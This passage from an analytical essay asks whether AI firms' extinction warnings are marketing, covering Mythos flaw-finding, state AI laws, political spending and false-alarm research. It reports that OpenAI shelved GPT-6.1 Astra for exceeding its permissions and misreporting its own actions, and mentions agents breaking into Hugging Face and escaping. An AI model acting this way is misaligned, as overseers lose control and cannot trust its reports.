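One of those companies was OpenAI. In August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, Fried reported. Five months after mocking Anthropic's restrictions, Altman's company had adopted similar ones. It had also paused some of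 its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI. That would be an expensive way to get publicity, which weakens the cynical explanation that OpenAI was copying a successful sales technique.

### What outsiders found

Security experts first complained that Anthropic had shown too little evidence. In April, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the public catalogue and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing. Doubt was reasonable, but the search was a weak test because researchers usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while its developer prepares a fix.

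Better evidence came in May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is especially useful because the main question was whether Mythos was more dangerous than models already on sale. Anthropic chose these results for its own update, but Mozilla had no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own browser.

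In July, Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The work took 60 hours of model time and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" (July 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (September 2026). Their withdrawal is strong outside confirmation of the result. Nobody had been using HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk.

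The number of newly recorded software flaws also rose sharply, passing 100,000 for 2026 by mid-November. That was over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credited most of the surge to AI (Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025", November 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security's "Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws", October 2026). These totals support Anthropic's claim that AI would transform the search for flaws. They are weaker evidence about Mythos, because other companies' models find flaws too. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic, about 0.5%, though Microsoft and other partners may have used Mythos without crediting it.

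### Few of the flaws have been fixed

The restricted release was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws, and Anthropic's results on fixes look much weaker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026) reported that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings but that its public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Of those fixes, 15 had appeared since early September. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, said the lack of evidence at the launch had made him wonder whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign".

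Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes the result look worse than it was. Most of the findings were candidates that nobody had checked, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to the people who maintain the software. Anthropic (2026) gave a higher figure of 629 fixes on the dashboard that accompanies the ledger, but that is still only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Garrity's analysis against the dashboard and judged part of the criticism sound and part a misreading. He also pointed out that the dashboard covers only open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Outsiders cannot count the fixes that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products.

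Anthropic blames a shortage of people. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), the company said it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Some of the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, had also asked Anthropic to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports written by AI, a problem similar to the automated spam that OpenAI had feared in 2019.

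The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of 34 reports he had analysed weren't vulnerabilities and another six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity connects these reports with Anthropic's new scanning service, which leaves the checking to maintainers. The 94.2% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to the quality of the reports that maintainers who use that service will receive.

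Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. That doesn't follow, because Anthropic's researchers were looking for flaws so that developers could fix them before attackers found them, and they would hope to see few attacks. Anthropic warned about what attackers could do if they had such a model themselves. If thousands of flaws remain unfixed, that warning becomes more serious, but the head start for defenders has achieved less than Anthropic promised.

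### From restricted model to product

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models like Mythos safely. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the release came just over a week after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares.

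Anthropic blocked Fable 5's answers on high-risk subjects in biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases a weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, stayed restricted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported roughly 200 Glasswing partners by then, in more than 15 countries.

Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. That may well be true, since Anthropic announced in April that it was working on them. But outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards improved greatly in eighteen days or Anthropic lowered its standard. Anthropic had spent two months describing a powerful model that most people couldn't buy, which a company might also do to build demand before a launch.

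### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. They measured whether the model stayed within its permissions and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

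OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra when it was almost ready. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The loss was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, points out that customers had plenty of other new models to buy, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

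The decision could still have improved OpenAI's reputation. The company was preparing to sell shares, and Altman had just backed Amodei's call to slow down. In August OpenAI had paused some work while Anthropic insisted it didn't need to pause, a contrast Axios drew in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Cancelling a model would reinforce the impression that OpenAI was now the more careful company.

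But OpenAI's reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra would make a strange advertisement. GPT-2 was supposedly dangerous because it wrote so well, and Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws, so each warning was also a compliment to the product. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and exceeded its instructions, which are serious defects in software meant to work unsupervised. A customer who heard about them might reasonably have wondered about OpenAI's other models. The cancellation looks more like a company holding back a defective product. This suggests that OpenAI took its tests seriously, but it is little evidence of whether its leaders believe AI could cause human extinction.

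In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objected that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company under more financial pressure might have released the same model, and outsiders might not have known about the test results.

### Telling a warning from a promotion

Four features help to distinguish a warning from a promotion, but each needs some care.

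Anthropic made its claims unusually easy to check. It publishes a digital fingerprint for each flaw in its ledger, and once it is safe to reveal the details, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint. But an accurate claim about what a product can do is also good advertising, so checking shows whether a company exaggerated its claims, not why it made them.

Outside testing is more convincing if the company doesn't choose the testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral body decide who gets early access to a model, so that testers needn't fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. Anthropic chose its own Glasswing partners, although it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

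Giving up revenue is a costly signal only if the company would otherwise have earned it. OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2, because researchers at the time usually shared their models for free. Anthropic delayed general sales of Mythos but planned to charge selected organisations two and a half times what Fable 5 would later cost.

Restricting a model to people who need it for defence makes sense if the danger is real, but it also makes the model seem exclusive and lets a company favour large customers. Such limits are therefore most persuasive as a safety measure when the people who get access aren't also the company's best sales prospects.

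| Feature | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos (2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | Its abilities, yes; future misuse was only a forecast | Largely, though partners' own fixes are hidden | Hardly, without access to the model or the tests |
| Outside testing | Four research partners, and students who built copies | UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla and hired security firms | Press reports cite only OpenAI's own tests |
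| Revenue forgone | Little or none | About two months of general sales | Sales from a planned October launch |
| Who got access | Research partners, then everyone | About 50 organisations, later roughly 200; the public got a version with safeguards | No customers |

Mythos does best on the first two features, and its warning was largely accurate. The warning was also excellent advertising, so Altman could be right about the marketing even though the danger was real. GPT-6.1 Astra is nearly the reverse. OpenAI gave up sales of the model it was criticising, although it had other new ones to sell. But the public has to take OpenAI's word for what the tests found. OpenAI could fix that by letting independent evaluators examine the models it shelves as well as the ones it sells.

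## Do the warnings distract from present harms or win companies favourable rules?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about the harm AI already does, and there is little sign that the warnings have diverted money or legislation from those problems. The suspicion of regulatory capture, that companies use the warnings to get rules that hurt smaller rivals, is harder to dismiss. But the main state laws so far apply only to large developers, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive have funded opposing sides in the political fight over regulation. The suspicions of distraction and regulatory capture are both part of the argument that the warnings are marketing, and unlike a speaker's motives, they can be checked against surveys, budgets and laws.

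### The distraction claim

In June 2023, shortly after company heads signed the extinction statement, the editors of the science journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also complained about "fearmongering narratives", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that examines the editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, later called fears for human existence exaggerated. The Lords said these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though they didn't rule out a catastrophe.

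People have limited attention, but reading about extinction doesn't necessarily take attention away from AI's present harms. Someone may read about extinction instead of football, or may become curious about AI and go on to read about biased software as well.

Executives at some AI companies have made the same complaint. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called long debates about extinction an absurd use of people's time, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, worried that futuristic predictions would crowd out more immediate challenges. Their objections suggest that they did not see talk of extinction as a useful diversion from the industry's failings.

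### Three experiments on readers

The best evidence about individual readers comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

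In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then judged several possible outcomes of AI. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up different things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions. The table shows how the answers of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from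 those of the control group.

| What people judged | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, three differences remained significant: both for existential harm, and the +0.18 for immediate harm in February. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and may have raised it slightly.

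The −0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment, partly an attempt to replicate the earlier two, found no such fall. Its reported P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The two results may differ by chance or because of the experiments' designs. In May, half the participants were British and each person rated only one immediate harm, whereas in June everyone was American and rated all of them.

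People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. This agrees with YouGov's finding that far more Americans are very concerned about deepfakes than about the end of the human race. But people in the groups rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if one of them threatens humanity's existence. Many probably answered the impact question without comparing the two, so I wouldn't give their answers much weight in either direction.

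These experiments are good evidence that worry about extinction doesn't push other worries out of people's heads. But they measured ratings, and someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten and still have only one donation to make. Editors, foundations and legislatures also have limited space, money and time, and reading five headlines in an online survey doesn't resemble the choices they face. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore treat the effects on news agendas, funding and regulators' attention as still open. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. There appears to be no replication yet apart from the researchers' own third experiment.

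### Newsrooms, foundations and legislatures

Pedersen's counts of news themes can't show whether extinction displaced other stories about AI, so the evidence on public attention is indirect. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the burst of extinction warnings in spring 2023 than before it. Several critics who focus on present harms, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst than before. Interest in AI generally was growing at the time, so their audience might have grown even more without the warnings.

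Grant funding for work on AI's present harms also grew in the first months after the warnings, though critics had predicted it would shrink. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August grant is weak evidence of how warnings issued that spring affected funding.

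Distraction would do the most damage in legislation. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned about attention being diverted from present harms, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on issues including deepfakes and workers' rights.

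The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable, but it meant those subjects got less attention than extinction at a meeting that presidents and prime ministers were watching.

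*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument, including the one about legislatures, and judges the argument largely unsupported. It points out that even if politicians did write more bills about future AI, they wouldn't necessarily be neglecting present AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He now thinks that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have often helped each other in policy fights, despite their reluctance to work together.

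Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before the most widely heard extinction warnings so far, which came in September 2026. The local votes on data centres that November are some indication that those warnings did not distract people from present harms, because voters in ten states were still thinking about electricity bills and water eight weeks later.

### How rules could favour the companies that ask for them

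A law that applies equally to all AI developers can still burden small ones more. Suppose it required every developer to test its models and file safety reports, at a cost of $5 million a year. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would have to spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend less than a hundredth of one per cent of its revenue.

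Licences could do more harm to competition, especially from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A licensing authority would probably want developers to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw it if something went wrong. Developers can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied, so these conditions would amount to a ban on releasing free open-weight models, which are the cheapest alternative to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

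In 2023, critics such as Emad Mostaque worried that the licences Sam Altman suggested would give OpenAI a "moat" against competitors. OpenAI tried to answer this worry in *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but not of technology far below that level. That would exempt most start-ups, but not OpenAI's most serious competition, an open-weight developer that had nearly caught up with it.

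David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

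Sacks was out of government when he repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Sacks's prediction that an AI regulator would make models wait in line for approval, as drivers do at the Department of Motor Vehicles, the American licensing office notorious for its queues. Kahn replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, despite the many rules they have to obey. He grants that big chains probably find compliance easier. His example shows that regulation needn't kill competition, but training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, and losing a competitor matters more in a market that has only a handful.

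### What the state laws require

Sacks' accusation is easier to assess now that three states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI. The New York details come from The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), and the Illinois details come mainly from Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
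| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers, with an exemption below $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
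| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

A start-up with $10 million in revenue has no obligations under the California or New York law, so the simplest version of the capture argument, that large companies want rules that burden small rivals, fails for both. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic supported California's exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. A company with that aim would hardly have proposed it. The exemption also leaves a safety gap, since a new laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a very powerful model and stay exempt because it had no revenue yet.

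A subtler form of capture is still possible among the companies above the revenue threshold. A $5 million compliance bill is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, more than a hundred times the share it is for Anthropic. Anthropic was also publishing a safety framework voluntarily before any state required one, so SB 53 required little new of it while obliging its large competitors to publish frameworks too. A company might want such a law out of ordinary self-interest or because it sincerely thought everyone should publish frameworks, and the law would look the same in either case. The law's costs are small relative to OpenAI's and Google's revenues, though, so it would be a weak way to hold them back.

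The Decoder describes Anthropic as the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and mentions reports that OpenAI had put legal pressure on the bill's supporters. Most large AI companies don't seem to have expected the law to help them, as they might have if strict rules favoured large companies in general.

Talking about danger can also bring a company rules that it didn't ask for. Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 explaining how dangerous models like its Mythos and Fable could be. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, so Anthropic could not sell it to foreign customers. The government lifted its export controls on the Mythos and Fable models after Anthropic added more safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

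### Open-weight models

The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a lower price. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others then published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. According to Quartz (2026), Google and OpenAI signed it over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

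Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. Amodei answered that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and conceded that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition". He wanted mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. He also asked for tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments, and for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a better one.

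All three proposals would help Anthropic commercially. The testing rule would fall hardest on developers who give away models nearly as good as Anthropic's, because a published model that fails a later test can't be withdrawn for repair as a closed one can. A crackdown on distillation would stop competitors from copying Claude cheaply, which Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing. Amodei has a safety argument for each proposal. On testing, he argues that someone planning a biological attack may have an advantage over the defenders, and that a capable model could increase it. Open-weight models are harder to make safe after release, so a regulator concerned only with safety could propose the same rule as a company trying to hold back its competitors.

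Whether such a rule amounts to capture would depend on its details. Amodei made roughly this point in August, and added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Outsiders could check this claim by looking at who sets the tests, what they cost, and whether an open-weight model can pass them in practice.

### Money in elections

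People connected with the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have put large sums into opposite sides of the American political fight over AI regulation. Most of the money has gone through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the super PACs on this side aim to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who push for them. Public First (not the London polling firm of that name), a network that appeared some months later to counter Leading the Future, says it favours tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the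 money isn't spent on elections.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act, lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

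Spending totals can obscure this conflict. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave ahead of the midterms to elect candidates who will advance "their preferred policies". The total is enough for the centre's purpose, which is to argue for stricter limits on political money. Testing the capture argument requires knowing which policies each donor preferred, and the total doesn't show this because it adds Amodei's money to Brockman's.

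Brockman's donations count against the idea that OpenAI warned of extinction in order to get strict rules. In 2023 Altman signed the extinction statement and suggested licences, but two years later Brockman, the company's president, was paying for a campaign against the states that had begun to regulate. These positions can be compatible, because a company may prefer one federal law that it helped to shape to several state laws that it didn't, and Altman said in September 2026 that he would welcome a consistent federal framework. But telling the public that its product might kill them doesn't help a company that mainly wants fewer rules. OpenAI's critics would have a better case if they accused it of inconsistency between its warnings and its president's political spending.

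By the autumn the AI industry's political spending had become a liability. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". If the warnings were supposed to make politicians friendlier to the companies, they worked badly. President Trump also rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

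### The antitrust suit

Companies could also profit from a slowdown without any new law, by agreeing to compete less. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google of doing this in a suit filed in federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Amodei had published his essay calling for slower development on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with it the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement among competitors and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying US customers of these services.

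They are right that if four rivals improve their products more slowly, customers get less for the same price and the companies save a lot of money on computing. But it would be harder to prove that a deal existed, since three people who approve of an essay haven't necessarily promised each other anything. Amodei had seen the legal danger, and in his essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A real safety agreement would need such a waiver, but a cartel would benefit from it too. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

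The subscribers don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or for the exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The people he is suing are the ones best known for issuing such warnings. Rowley argues that governments should write the rules, whereas Sacks fears rules that the companies have asked for.

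### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested something closer to an actual agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the right next word (or piece of a word) a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

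Altman and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows, and quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Brockman put his name to both the essay and the donations to Leading the Future. He may distinguish between limits that companies choose and rules that states impose, or he may have changed his mind after AI agents escaped over the summer.

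Anthropic replied within a week with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, and doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies that had agreed to limit only the first stage could therefore put more effort into the second.

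Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Unlike a licence, a limit of this kind would hold back the leaders first and leave everyone behind them free to catch up, including Moonshot, which has no part in the discussion. That is roughly the reverse of regulatory capture. The leaders would still gain, because none of them would have to keep outspending the others just to stay level. A common ceiling on quality, agreed by the largest sellers, would also be much easier for the subscribers' lawyers to challenge than an essay and three approving replies.

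## Do repeated warnings cost credibility?

False alarms can make people less willing to act on the next warning, but in studies of weather forecasts the effect ranges from large to undetectable. Extinction warnings are harder to count as false alarms because most don't name a date. Forecasters who confidently name one put their credibility at much greater risk. Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but polls suggest they do so for reasons other than repeated warnings.

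### Crying wolf about AI

Jones (2026) accuses the leaders of AI companies of raising false alarms, like the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable whom the villagers ignored when a real wolf came. He wrote the article, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, in October for Pull The Plug, a British campaign group. He says that the leaders have been announcing disasters for years, that "None of that has come to pass", and that journalists repeat their round numbers without asking for evidence. As a result, he says, the public no longer knows what to believe.

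Jones calls the threat from AI "very real" and gives the examples of AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He complains that exaggeration makes those dangers harder to take seriously, which harms the public as well as the people who exaggerate.

Jones's list of failed predictions is less convincing. Bill Gates promised in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg promised that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse, and Elon Musk promised that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. These failed promises are a good reason to distrust technology executives' forecasts, but they were not warnings, and none was about AI. Jones also counts the May 2023 extinction warning among those that did not come true, although it gave no date.

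He offers no evidence that people believe the warnings less than they used to. For that to happen, false alarms would have to weaken people's response to later warnings, and the public would have to regard the extinction warnings as false alarms.

### False alarms in the laboratory and in tornado country

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described some of the earliest experiments on false alarms in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock in a few minutes, measured signs of fear such as heart rate while they waited, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, they were less afraid. But they had little besides the first threat to help them judge the second, and because they could do nothing to protect themselves, the experiments did not test whether people also stop taking precautions after a false alarm.

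Tornado warnings provide a test outside the laboratory, because about 75% of those issued in the United States are false alarms. In *The societal impact of the tornado warning process*, Simmons and Sutter (2008) noted that people widely assumed, with little evidence, that false alarms made the public complacent. The share of false alarms varies across the country, so the two economists could test this assumption by checking whether tornadoes killed more people where the share was higher.

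*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* tests this on tornadoes from 1986 onwards using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding other measured factors constant. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. These are large increases, but a regression can't account for differences nobody has measured. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to predict or houses that offer less protection.

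Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings. Their impression of how often warnings were false was unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied the Carolina coast, where officials ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. They similarly found that the first evacuation, a false alarm, had little influence on whether people left the second time.

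The tornado results may conflict less than they seem to, because surveys record what people say they do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. Someone can sincerely intend to take shelter and still spend an extra minute at the window because the last three warnings were false alarms.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) measured decisions directly in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a computerised adviser. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. The researchers varied how often the adviser recommended salt on nights that turned out to be mild. People followed the advice less when it was often wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective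 If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that this cry-wolf effect was statistically significant but moderate. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference, and giving people the probability of freezing helped more.

Applying any of these numbers to AI would be unwise. Participants in the salting game learned the next morning whether the advice had been right, and a tornado warning is over within an hour or so. The same weather office also issues warnings repeatedly, so the public can learn how reliable it is. Extinction warnings come from rival companies, former employees and academics, and hardly any can yet be judged right or wrong. They also rarely ask ordinary people to do anything, so any effect of false alarms will show up in what people believe and which policies they support.

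### How much a quiet year should count

Since 2023, many people have heard warnings that AI could kill everyone, and it hasn't. How much less they should trust the people who warned them depends on what those people predicted, and can be worked out with a simple calculation.

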